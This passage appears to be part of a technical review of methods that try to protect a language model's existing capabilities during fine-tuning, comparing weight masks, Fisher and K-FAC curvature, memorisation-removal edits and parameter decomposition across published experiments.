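Drift-value estimates how much the network's internal signals will change if training moves a weight. A layer computes y = Wx. If the weight in row i and column j changes by δ, output i changes by δxⱼ, whatever value the weight had before. Adam and similar optimisers take steps of roughly the same size for every weight, so Aguilar treats all the δ as equally large, with random signs. The expected squared disturbance is then proportional to a sum of one score per weight:

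rᵢ² × (average of xⱼ²),

where rᵢ² measures how strongly output i affects what the feed-forward block passes on. The averages come from running the model on reference data, with no labels or gradients.

Drift-value ignores the size of the weight, unlike Wanda's score. Suppose two weights, 1 and 0.01, multiply the same input and feed equally influential outputs. Wanda scores the first 100 times higher, which is correct for pruning because deleting it changes the output 100 times as much. Drift-value scores them equally because a training step that changes either weight by 0.001 has the same effect on its output.

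This probably explains why the pruning scores did so poorly here. A protection method has to identify which weights fine-tuning can safely change, while Wanda and RIA estimate which weights the network can do without. The two scores that measure the effect of a small change to a weight, Fisher and drift-value, performed best.

Most of drift-value's benefit comes from the inputs. Ranking weights only by the average of xⱼ² retained 0.492, compared with 0.500 for the full score in the same set of runs. Freezing the weights with the strongest input signals is a very crude rule, but it works almost as well as using Fisher information.

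### Different masks, same retention

If a score identified the weights that carry a capability, it should pick mostly the same weights each time. Aguilar measured the overlap of two masks as the number of weights in both divided by the number in either. Two random masks of this size would overlap by about 0.21.

| Masks compared | Drift-value | Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| Two samples of 12 short prompts | 0.893 | 0.690 |
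| Two samples of 8 blocks of Wikipedia text | 0.663 | 0.438 |
| Two samples of 512 blocks | 0.933 | 0.755 |
| Before training and after 40 passes, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.745 | 0.471 |
| Before training and after 40 passes, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.761 | 0.546 |

An overlap of 0.438 means that two Fisher masks shared about 61% of their frozen weights. Yet masks from 8 blocks retained 0.510 on average and masks from 512 blocks retained 0.512. Many of the frozen weights can evidently be swapped for others without affecting the results of these tests, so we learn little from the rank of an individual weight.

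Ranking the weights below the very highest scores also helped. When Aguilar froze the top 5% by drift-value and filled the rest of the mask at random, retention on Qwen3-1.7B was 0.032 lower than with the full ranking. That difference is a little under half of the full ranking's advantage over a fully random mask.

Another control replaced the reference text with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Masks computed on these tokens worked about as well as masks computed on real text. The difference was 0.002 in favour of random tokens for drift-value and 0.012 in favour of real text for Fisher, both below the threshold. Since random tokens contain no science, common sense or grammar, the scores must pick out weights that matter for nearly any input, or at least do so well enough for these tests. This is useful for someone who has no suitable reference data, but it is evidence against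 the idea that such masks find the weights that serve a particular ability.

This result conflicts with what Xu and colleagues found for pruning, where whether programming ability survived depended on the reference data. One possible reason is that freezing weights is much less disruptive than deleting them. Another is that the retention tests, HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and SciQ, require the model to rank ready-made answers, not to write a program or carry out a long calculation. Xu and colleagues' pruned model still did well on common-sense tests after losing almost all its programming ability, so a mask that preserves scores on such tests could easily fail to protect an emerged capability. Aguilar also tested MMLU, which covers more subjects in the same format, and Drift-value beat the random mask by 0.0311, barely over the threshold.

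The last two rows of the table show that Fisher scores go out of date as training continues. This reduced retention in one setting. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Fisher and drift-value were level after 40 passes through the new facts, but after 160 passes drift-value retained 0.043 more. Recomputing the Fisher mask every 20 passes removed nearly all of this difference. In three other settings, the two scores were still level after 160 passes. EWC's scores could go out of date in the same way because they are also computed once per task.

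### When the inputs to a frozen weight change

A frozen weight can stop serving its function if its inputs change. Aguilar tested this with VGG-8, a small image network trained first to classify photographs from CIFAR-100 and then to read digits in photographs of house numbers. In this test, the mask froze whole units along with their weights. In one version, trainable units kept their connections into the frozen ones, so training could change the frozen units' inputs. In the other, Aguilar cut those connections but kept the ones from frozen units to trainable units.

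This experiment used DEFT and Aguilar's removal-value as scores, rather than Fisher or drift-value. Removal-value ranks the units in a layer by their contribution, measured as the typical strength of a unit's activation times the combined size of its outgoing weights. DEFT (Mobahi and Bartlett, 2026) starts from a similar measure but recalculates it while removing units one at a time. The table shows accuracy on the original photographs, averaged over 20 runs.

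| Frozen units | 40% frozen, connections kept | 40% frozen, connections cut | 70% frozen, connections kept | 70% frozen, connections cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.4% | 5.0% | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| DEFT | 6.2% | 13.9% | 5.1% | 52.1% |
| Removal-value | 6.7% | 18.5% | 5.6% | 57.3% |

Accuracy on the new digits was about 81% throughout. With 70% of units frozen and the connections cut, choosing units by removal-value beat choosing them at random by 49 points. With the connections kept, it did slightly worse than random. All the masks with connections kept left accuracy close to 5%, the level expected from guessing among 20 classes.

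Another control in this experiment used no mask and trained every weight at a twentieth of the learning rate. It retained 32.6%, more than any mask that froze 40% of the units, even with the connections cut, and reached the same accuracy on the digits. Because lowering the learning rate is so easy, protection methods ought to be compared with it as well as with a random mask.

Frozen weights are harder to isolate in a language model because each layer reads from and adds to a running total called the residual stream, so a change in one layer reaches all the later ones. Aguilar traced the disturbance that reached a set of frozen units in Qwen3-1.7B after fine-tuning. About half came from attention, a quarter from trainable feed-forward units, and a quarter from other frozen units, whose outputs had changed because their inputs had. As the VGG-8 result would suggest, choosing whole units by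 removal-value was no better than choosing them at random in most of the language-model tests, although it was better at two mask sizes under ordinary rounding.

Fisher and drift-value masks beat random ones in language models even though these paths stay open, probably because they freeze the weights whose movement would most disturb the rest of the network. This limits the changes that reach everything downstream. Removal-value picks the units that contribute most to the network's signals, which is closer to carrying a capability, but freezing those units achieved little unless their inputs were also protected. Aguilar didn't use Fisher or drift-value to choose units in VGG-8, so this contrast partly compares two kinds of network. Still, a good result for a Fisher mask shows that moving the frozen weights would have been harmful, but it doesn't show that those weights carry the ability.

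### Training the high-scoring weights instead

Some methods reverse the procedure and train only the weights with high scores. Wang and colleagues' method, PIECE, does this with the top 0.1%. Besides Fisher information on the new task, they tried a score that divides the size of the average gradient by the root mean square of the gradients:

|average of g| / √(average of g²).

This second score is high when the new examples would move a weight in the same direction. If four examples each give one weight a gradient of +1, its score is 1. If they give a second weight gradients of +10, −10, +10 and −10, its score is 0 because the gradients cancel out. Fisher information would be 100 times higher for the second weight.

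The table shows averages over three task orders. HumanEval measures retention, and the middle column is the average score on the new tasks at the end of training.

| Method | HumanEval, Llama3-8B | New tasks, Llama3-8B | HumanEval, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train all weights | 0.2 | 29.7 | 59.8 |
| EWC | 0.8 | 34.7 | 58.1 |
| MIGU | 2.0 | 42.0 | 39.6 |
| LoRA | 28.7 | 40.8 | 48.6 |
| Train normalisation weights only | 31.3 | 30.9 | 48.2 |
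| PIECE, Fisher | 30.7 | 41.5 | 50.8 |
| PIECE, second score | 34.2 | 46.5 | 58.9 |

Llama3-8B kept its ability to program when trained with PIECE but lost almost all of it with EWC. On the larger Qwen3-14B, which was trained for only one pass through each task, ordinary fine-tuning did as well as the better version of PIECE and scored 9 points higher than the Fisher version. Each result comes from a single random seed, and one HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 points.

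The comparison with EWC is less favourable to PIECE than it seems. EWC computed its scores on the earlier tasks in the sequence, and in the main order the only programming task came last, so no programming examples were used to decide which weights to protect. Wang and colleagues also set EWC's penalty strength λ to 0.5 and report no search for a better value, although the right λ can vary by orders of magnitude. EWC scored almost the same on HumanEval as training with no protection, so the penalty may have been too weak.

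PIECE trains weights with high Fisher values, while EWC holds such weights in place. These choices don't contradict each other, because PIECE computes the values on the new task and EWC computes them on the old ones. Suppose moving a weight in the right direction lowers the new task's loss by g per unit, and the weight's Fisher value on the old task is F. Lowering the new task's loss by 1 through this weight alone means moving it by 1/g, which raises the old task's loss by about ½F/g².

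| | g on the new task | F on the old task | Distance needed | Damage to the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight A | 10 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Weight B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

EWC would hold A four times as tightly as B, yet training A does 25 times less damage for the same progress. For a given amount of progress, training does the least damage on the weights with the highest g²/F. PIECE's Fisher version uses only the numerator of this fraction and EWC uses only the denominator, so whether either method succeeds can depend on the part it leaves out. Wang and colleagues list separating the weights that matter for fine-tuning from those that matter for stability as future work.

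Wang and colleagues also checked whether tasks interfere more when their masks overlap. On Llama3-8B, the correlation between overlap and forgetting was 0.01 for the Fisher version and −0.04 for the other, and it was also close to zero on Gemma2-2B. On Qwen3-14B, the correlations were −0.39 and −0.30, but neither was statistically significant. They take the lack of a clear correlation to suggest that PIECE can handle many tasks. It also undermines the simplest account of why masks work, in which each task is stored in its own selected weights and training those weights again overwrites it. However, eight tasks give only 28 pairs, too few to detect a correlation weaker than about 0.37.

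Neither the paper nor its supplement includes a random mask. The nearest comparison is MIGU, which also trained 0.1% of the weights but chose them by the size of their outputs. Llama3-8B lost almost all its programming ability when trained this way, so the choice of weights matters even when the mask is this small. But we can't tell whether PIECE chose well or MIGU chose badly. In Subramanian and colleagues' test, training random weights worked better than training the highest-ranked ones. Training a random 0.1% might therefore preserve as much of the model's existing ability as PIECE does, though the model would probably learn the new tasks more slowly.

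The row for normalisation weights, which rescale the signals between layers, supports the same conclusion. Training only these weights retained nearly as much programming ability as PIECE without any importance score, but the model learned much less. On this evidence, PIECE's scores may help more with learning new skills than with retaining old ones, since small changes to a small set of weights may largely preserve old skills without the scores.

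### Larger selections

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FGGM*, also compute Fisher information on the new task, but they train 30% of the weights. In each weight matrix, they add up the Fisher values of the weights that feed each output, then select whole rows. They tested the method on TRACE, the same eight-task benchmark that Wang and colleagues used. Using Qwen2 with 1.5 billion weights, they varied the share of frozen weights and measured retention as the average of six general tests.

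| Frozen weights | General tests | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.45 | 31.19 |
| None | 50.89 | 49.22 |
| 50% | 53.81 | 49.56 |
| 60% | 53.92 | 48.23 |
| 70% | 55.75 | 46.00 |
| 80% | 56.21 | 44.85 |
| 90% | 57.65 | 40.12 |

Freezing 70% of the weights, the standard setting, gives a general score 4.9 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning but a new-task score 3.2 points lower. Freezing more weights steadily trades new-task performance for general performance. Freezing half of them is more impressive, since it improves the general score without lowering the new-task score.

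Tan and colleagues didn't compare any of these settings with a random mask, and Aguilar's random masks show the same upward trend. On Qwen3-1.7B, retention rose from 0.388 to 0.423 to 0.471 as the share of randomly frozen feed-forward weights rose from 20% to 35.2% to 50%, with no loss of acquisition. The best evidence for FGGM's Fisher scores is the comparison with MIGU at the same 70%. FGGM was ahead by 0.5 points on the general tests and 1.9 on the new tasks, and by about 2 points on both with a larger model. Every masked model in the table scored higher on the general tests than the original model, so fine-tuning must have taught the masked models something useful for those tests, and the scores don't measure retention alone.

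In *LIFT the Veil for the Truth*, Liu, Pang and colleagues (2025) train the weights that appear most fragile. Their method, LIFT, needs no reference data. It approximates each weight matrix by keeping only its strongest directions, then trains the 5% of original weights in the positions where the approximation has its largest entries. It updates this selection periodically during training.

In an experiment to show that these weights matter, adding random noise to them in LLaMA-2-7B sharply raised perplexity. As noise was added to more of the selected weights, the probability the model gave to "Spain" after "Madrid is located in the country of" fell to zero. Arithmetic accuracy also dropped to zero in a version fine-tuned on mathematics. The same noise had little effect when added to weights selected by other criteria.

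Training only these weights gave LLaMA-3-8B an average of 81.8% on seven arithmetic tests, compared with 80.2% for training all the weights and 79.4% for LoRA, even though the logic of EWC implies that these weights should change least. Liu and colleagues also report that LIFT kept up to 20% more of the model's knowledge in other fields than either alternative. In tests of OLieRA, a variant of LoRA, better results likewise came with more movement along directions of high Fisher information.

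But noise, unlike gradient descent, doesn't move the weights together towards a lower loss. Like weight A above, a weight can be very sensitive to noise and still be a good place to make a small change in the right direction. However, LIFT's success doesn't extend to every score that finds fragile weights. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the top-ranked weights, their models did badly.

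*TRACE* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method unrelated to the benchmark of the same name. The method first fine-tunes the model briefly on each task and compares the result with the original. One version scores each parameter by combining how far it moved with its Fisher information. The other favours parameters that moved in a different direction for the current task than for the others, so it needs data from all the tasks in advance. The final training changes only the top-scoring 5% of parameters.

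In the TRACE experiments, LLaMA3-8B was trained on mathematics, then medicine, then programming, and its scores on one test for each were averaged. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 27.5, LoRA 46.3 and the two versions of TRACE 58.1 and 63.3. None of the four baselines trains a random 5% of the parameters, so this comparison doesn't show whether choosing them by score works better than choosing them at random. As with FGGM, the number of trainable weights mattered a lot. TRACE beat the best baseline when it trained between 1% and 30% of the parameters, and fell below it from 40% upwards.

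TRACE probably doesn't select individual weights. Its second version compares directions by cosine similarity, which for two single numbers can only be +1 or −1, so its "parameters" are presumably whole matrices or other groups of weights. Han and colleagues also copied selections from LLaMA3-8B to Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model with a different design, by matching each layer with the one that responded most similarly to a set of examples. The copied selection averaged 76.3, compared with 75.3 for the selection computed on Qwen2.5-14B itself. Individual weights in two separately trained models don't correspond to each other, so the copied selection must have worked because it chose suitable layers and types of matrix. A random mask with the same number of weights in each matrix might have done just as well.

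## Does a capability sit in single weights or in directions across many?

When a network stores several functions in the same weights, no mask can separate them. Freezing or pruning by score can fail in this case because it assumes that the weights a capability needs are different from the ones it can spare. Some researchers therefore look for capabilities in directions, which are combinations of changes to many weights.

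### Several functions in the same weights

Networks can represent more features than they have units, which researchers call superposition. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes a small network that learns 100 separate functions with only 50 neurons. The network spreads each function over several neurons, so each neuron takes part in several functions. This works because only a few of the 100 inputs are active at a time, so the functions seldom interfere.

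Each input also reaches the neurons as a random pattern across 1,000 numbers, so a weight that connects one of those numbers to a neuron affects nearly every function the neuron serves. Deleting that weight would slightly damage many functions without removing any.

A direction in weight space is a list of changes, one per weight, in fixed proportions. For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs has four weights, and its matrix can be written as the sum of two components.

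| | Whole matrix | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, −1 |
| Second row | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| Output for input (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Output for input (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) |

Suppose the network uses the input (1, 1) for one function and (1, −1) for another. Subtracting component B removes the second function and leaves the first intact, although it changes all four weights. Setting a single weight to zero damages both functions. Without the top-left weight, for example, the outputs become (1, 4) and (−1, −2).

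A mask can't protect the first function while leaving the second free to change. Changing any single weight changes the output for (1, 1), so the first function is safe only if all four weights are frozen. A rule about directions could instead let the two weights in each row change only by equal and opposite amounts, which would change the second function as much as training requires without affecting the first.

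### Finding directions with K-FAC

The diagonal of the Fisher matrix can't identify such directions, but the full matrix can. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Martens and Grosse devised in 2015 to speed up training, approximates it one weight matrix at a time. The gradient for the weight in row i and column j is gᵢaⱼ, where aⱼ is the input that the weight multiplies and gᵢ is the gradient at output i. The exact Fisher entry for two weights is the average of gᵢaⱼgₖaₗ. K-FAC replaces this with the average of gᵢgₖ times the average of aⱼaₗ, or

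F ≈ G ⊗ A,

where G is the average of ggᵀ, A is the average of aaᵀ, and ⊗ means that each entry of G multiplies the whole of A. For a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, the exact version has 5.6 trillion entries, while G and A have about 10 million between them.

This requires assuming that layers don't interact and that a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs. *AI Engram* (2026) states both assumptions. The second fails if, for example, rare inputs tend to come with large gradients.

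The eigenvectors of G and A are the directions they stretch without turning, and the eigenvalues are the stretch factors. An eigenvector u of G and an eigenvector v of A together give a matrix uvᵀ, which maps the part of the input along v to an output along u. This matrix is a direction in weight space, and K-FAC estimates the curvature along it as the product of the two eigenvalues.

In the example with four weights, suppose 99% of inputs are (1, 1), 1% are (1, −1), and both outputs matter equally and independently. The average square of each input is 1, so the diagonal Fisher gives all four weights the same score. K-FAC separates the two functions because A has eigenvalues of 1.98 along (1, 1) and 0.02 along (1, −1).

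The curvature separates the components by how often the network uses them. A penalty based on it would be 15.84 for deleting component A and only 0.04 for deleting component B, even though the network can compute the second function only through B.

### Sharp alone, flat on average

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used K-FAC to separate memorised text from more general abilities. They expected memorised text to depend on directions of *low* curvature, which at first seems to contradict findings that link memorisation to high curvature. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, gave 1–10% of training images wrong labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them, and found that they could identify those images by their high curvature.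 *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that curvature is also higher for training images that a diffusion model copies than for those it doesn't. These last two papers measured how the loss responds to changes in the image, not in the weights, but Merullo and colleagues expect single memorised examples to have high curvature with respect to the weights too.

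The two findings are consistent because a direction can have high curvature on one example but low curvature on average. Suppose a model has 1,000 training examples, and all of them use one shared direction with a curvature of 1. Each memorised example also has a private direction, with a curvature of 100 for that example and zero for the rest. The private direction is 100 times as sharp as the shared one when measured on its own example, but its average curvature over all 1,000 examples is only 0.1, a tenth of the shared direction's.

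Averaging over examples dilutes these private directions. Merullo and colleagues write that the directions largely cancel, but "dilute" is more accurate because each example's contribution to the Fisher matrix is a square and so can't be negative. The same dilution lowers the diagonal Fisher scores of rarely used weights, so it affects rare skills as well as memorised text.

### Deleting the low-curvature directions

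Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training text is public, and computed G and A for its feed-forward matrices. In layer 22, the 50% of input directions with the lowest curvature responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised passages than to ordinary text. The 10% with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text.

They then deleted the low-curvature part of the weights. For each pair of eigenvectors, they computed the coefficient uᵀWv, which measures how much of that direction the matrix W contains. They kept the highest-curvature pairs that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the other coefficients to zero. In the example with four weights, this rule keeps component A and deletes component B. They edited two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. They chose these settings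 by trying many on passages they knew the model had memorised.

To test recitation, they gave the model 64 tokens of a memorised passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. In a second set, made up of historical quotations, the model had to supply the last eight tokens. They compared the K-FAC edit with two alternatives. BalancedSubnet uses examples of memorised text to learn a mask that deletes individual weights. Singular value decomposition (SVD) uses no data and splits a matrix into directions by how strongly the matrix amplifies them.

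| Edit | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet (single weights) | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| K-FAC (directions) | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD (directions) | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

Deleting single weights with BalancedSubnet stopped the model from reciting passages like those the mask had learned from, but worked much less well on quotations. It also made the model answer many memorised prompts with strings such as "measure measure measure", so the mask may have made the model produce nonsense without removing the memorised text. Deleting directions transferred better, which favours directions over single weights, but the comparison is not conclusive because the two methods also had different objectives.

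SVD ignores curvature but did about as well as K-FAC on this model, which weakens the case that curvature is what matters, although the SVD edits were to a different layer. K-FAC had a clearer advantage on the smaller OLMo-2 1B, which recited 27.7% of quotations after K-FAC edits and 39.6% after SVD edits.

Both edits removed more than spare weights. Perplexity rose from 19.04 to 22.84, which means that the loss on ordinary text rose by 0.18 per token, so deleting the directions together harmed the model. Some of the memorised text also survived. When Merullo and colleagues varied the position from which they prompted the edited model, the average length of its exact recitations doubled from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

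They got a cleaner result with vision transformers, image classifiers built from the same kinds of layers as language models. They trained one with random labels on 10% of its images, then deleted low-curvature directions from its first and last feed-forward layers. The edited model gave the memorised label for 3.5% of the mislabelled images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, so much of what the edit deleted was harmful, not just redundant. Curvature generally separated mislabelled from correctly labelled images more sharply in models trained with more weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at every step.

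### Arithmetic suffers along with memorised text

The language model's scores on other tasks show what else depended on the deleted directions.

| Task | Before | After | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |
| OpenBookQA, relevant fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% | 101% |
| TriviaQA, source text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
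| PopQA, from memory | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| GSM8K word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Object counting | 62.4% | 39.6% | 63% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |

The model could still find answers in a text and evaluate logical expressions, but it lost facts and much of its arithmetic ability. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%. *Understanding memorization via loss curvature*, a summary by the team's company, Goodfire, describes the edit as preserving reasoning, which is fair for Boolean logic but not for word problems that require arithmetic.

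Compounding errors can't easily explain the loss of arithmetic. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy also fell sharply on plain two-digit sums, which take a single step.

The evidence that logical reasoning survived the edit is weaker than the average suggests, because the original model could barely do some of the tasks. It scored 34.8% on tracking three shuffled objects, 20.4% with five and 15.2% with seven. These scores are all close to guessing, so they had little room to fall.

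Accuracy fell most on rare facts, as dilution predicts. It hardly changed on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% of its original value on naming a company's chief executive.

Low curvature therefore marked narrow use rather than redundancy. The affected abilities included arithmetic, one of the first examples of an emerged capability. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model memorised individual sums or used specialised directions to calculate precisely. In either case, a protection method that treated low-curvature directions as free to overwrite would leave arithmetic unprotected.

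*CrispEdit* (2026) inserts new facts into a language model and tries to preserve its existing capabilities by changing only low-curvature K-FAC components, roughly the ones that Merullo and colleagues deleted. The risk to arithmetic is smaller than in their experiment because *CrispEdit* changes these components instead of deleting them. The risk also depends on how much arithmetic the reference data contain, since more arithmetic raises the curvature of the directions that arithmetic uses.

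### Exact Fisher matrices and smaller networks

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the idea without K-FAC, using networks small enough to compute an exact Fisher matrix for each layer. They trained one, the image classifier ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. When they kept only the top 45 or so directions in the first layer, the network classified photographs almost as well as before but got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions, so no cut-off separated the two.

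They also trained a network on photographs, 10% of which had wrong labels. In one of the late layers, the top directions favoured the correct labels when they computed the Fisher matrix from correctly labelled photographs only. When they computed it from all the training data, the separation was much weaker, and it broke down when they edited every layer at once. In those cases, curvature clearly separated general knowledge from memorised errors only when the errors had already been removed from the reference data.

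In a third experiment, small transformers had to work out a hidden numerical rule from examples in the prompt. They first learned to do this for new rules, then lost some of that ability as they memorised the rules in their training set. Keeping only the top directions of one feed-forward layer recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules, while the same edit to an attention layer only made performance worse.

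Bernstein and colleagues also worked out mathematically when a useful feature gets lost among the noise. In their linear model, r input features carry information and d others are pure noise with a variance of 1. With n training examples, an informative feature disappears into the noise if its variance is below

1 + √(d / (n − r)).

With d = 100 and n − r = 400, the threshold is 1.5. Deleting low-curvature directions would therefore remove a feature with a variance of 1.4 along with the noise, even though the feature is stronger than any single noise feature. In this model, the deletion was worthwhile only when there were many wrong labels to forget.

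These results support the basic effect that Merullo and colleagues reported, but they come from experiments with small networks and artificial noise. The experiments don't test whether arithmetic in a large language model is as narrow as it seems. Bernstein and colleagues also warn that the differences between layers may change in larger models.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) provides more direct evidence about fine-tuning, though it examines directions in the change that training makes to the weights, not in the original weights. As OLMo 2 1B learned new facts, its accuracy on old ones collapsed, reaching its lowest point around step 80. Subtracting the single strongest direction from the change in each of 112 weight matrices kept accuracy on the old facts close to where it started. Subtracting a random direction made no difference.

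The random control may be too easy to beat, because a random direction usually contains only a tiny part of the change. A fairer control would remove a change of equal size. Even so, the old facts must still have been present in the fine-tuned weights, since removing one direction per matrix brought them back. A mask can't target such a change, because each direction can involve every weight in its matrix.

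### Splitting weights by what each input needs

K-FAC ranks directions by their average effect, so it underrates directions that matter for only a few inputs. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights into components based on which ones the network needs for each input. It could therefore identify a component as essential for a particular sum, even if that sum appears only once in a million pages of text.

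*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It writes the full list of weights as a sum of components, each as long as the original list. Training adjusts these components towards three goals:

- they add up to the original weights
- the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input
- each component is as simple as possible

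APD is meant to find the shortest description of what the network does on each input. It uses gradients to estimate which components matter for an input, then runs the network with only the top k. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey list several drawbacks: every component takes as much memory as the whole network, someone has to choose k in advance, and gradients are often a poor guide to what happens when a component is removed.

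Their own method, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), splits each weight matrix into simple matrices of the form uvᵀ, like components A and B in the earlier example. For every input, small helper networks give each component c an importance g between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the component by a random number m between g and 1, and runs the network with the matrix

W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ.

One part of the loss penalises any difference from the original output. Another penalises high values of g, and a third keeps the components' sum close to the original weights. A component can therefore have g = 0 only if the network gives nearly the same output when any amount of that component is removed, together with any amount of the other components with g = 0.

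This is a strict version of "removable together", applied to one input at a time. It correctly handles both cases where scores for single weights are misleading. Two copies of a needed signal can't both have g = 0, and two components that cancel each other out both count as important.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested SPD on toy networks whose mechanisms they mostly knew. One network represents five features in two dimensions. SPD found five components that matched the five columns of its weight matrix in direction and, to within about 1%, in length, while APD's components were about 10% too short. SPD also worked with 40 features in ten dimensions, and in versions with an extra layer that APD failed to decompose. In the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons, it found 100 components in the input matrix, one per function, and it recovered functions spread over two or three layers.

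The researchers were not sure beforehand how the output matrix of the 50-neuron network should be divided. APD had split it into about 100 pieces, one per function, while SPD treated it as a single block that is always in use. They concluded that APD was wrong, partly because SPD reproduced the network's computations more closely. SPD's result also depends on how heavily it penalises importance. When the penalty was too small, several components served the same function, and when it was too large, the output matrix split into pieces again. The right penalty is harder to identify in a network whose mechanisms are unknown.

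*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes an alternative called local loss landscape decomposition, which looks for directions that reproduce the gradients on individual examples. It also aims for a few active directions per example, but its directions don't have to add up to the network's weights.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a revised version of SPD to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They removed unimportant components at random, but also searched for the combinations whose removal did the most damage and trained the decomposition to withstand their removal. They divided the model, excluding its embedding matrices, into about 10,000 active components. An average of 205 of these (2.1%) mattered at each position in the text.

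A single component can involve every weight in its matrix, which is 2.4 million weights in the feed-forward layers. The network can therefore be sparse in directions while using every weight, rather than leaving 98% of them idle, so a mask over weights would miss this structure.

The decomposition is only approximate. The original model had a loss of 2.71, compared with 2.94 when only the components with any importance for each token were used. The original had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The search for damaging combinations revealed a larger problem.

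| Steps of search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

The search could remove components only to the extent that the method had rated them unimportant, but it still found combinations whose removal wrecked the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such a search isn't necessarily desirable. A protection method that relied on these ratings would still need to be tested against the changes that fine-tuning actually makes, because those changes are neither random nor selected to do the most damage.

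They used the components to trace how the model closes brackets and chooses between "his" and "her", and to edit by hand how it predicts emotions. These are promising signs that the components correspond to real mechanisms. But the model is about a hundredth the size of OLMo-2 7B, and most of the emerged capabilities that protection methods would need to preserve appear in much larger models.

### When functions overlap

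The overlap remains when weights are sorted into larger groups. In *LoKI*, Wang, Ping and colleagues scored whole rows of a feed-forward matrix, which they call knowledge vectors, in every layer of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. To score each row, they gradually scaled its output from zero to its actual value on MMLU questions and averaged the gradient of the model's answer along the way. The rows with the highest and lowest scores were concentrated in the same layers, so freezing or training whole layers would treat both kinds of row alike. *LoKI* instead trains the same number of low-scoring rows in every layer, and the team reports that choosing rows without this restriction made forgetting worse.

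The paper's scores may not measure contribution very well. The paper adapts integrated gradients, which normally multiplies the average gradient by the size of the output, but its formula omits this factor. A row with a large output and a small gradient could then rank low even if the model relies on it.

A single direction can also affect more than one behaviour. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) searched five Llama and Qwen models for weight directions specific to safe behaviour and found none. Directions that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful skills.

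The example with four weights shows why overlap makes protection harder. Training can change either function without affecting the other, and without moving the weights any further than usual, because their inputs, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles. If the second function used the input (1, 0.9) instead, training could still change it without affecting the first, but the weights would have to move 20 times as far to produce the same effect.

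## Can weights be tied to the stage of training at which a capability appeared?

Developers often save copies of a network, called checkpoints, during training. If one checkpoint lacks a capability and the next has it, the weights that changed in between seem likely to carry it. Researchers understand the mechanisms behind a few capabilities well enough to check this inference, and it can pick out the wrong weights.

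### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier in a text, the head makes "Potter" more likely after the next "Harry". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the token before it, which lets the induction head find the token that followed the earlier "Harry" and copy it.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a short window of training in which induction heads form and models change in several other ways. The window didn't coincide with a scheduled change in the learning rate, and it also appeared in small models trained on different data. During this window, the models got worse at predicting tokens that broke an earlier pattern, as we would expect if the new heads were responsible.

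*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained a small transformer whose loss suddenly fell to near zero just as induction heads formed in its second layer. In the finished model, cutting the direct connection from the first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points, to 99.98%. The same cut at earlier checkpoints showed that these heads had once contributed directly to the predictions. A record of which weights lowered the loss during training would therefore include direct contributions from these heads that the finished network no longer uses.

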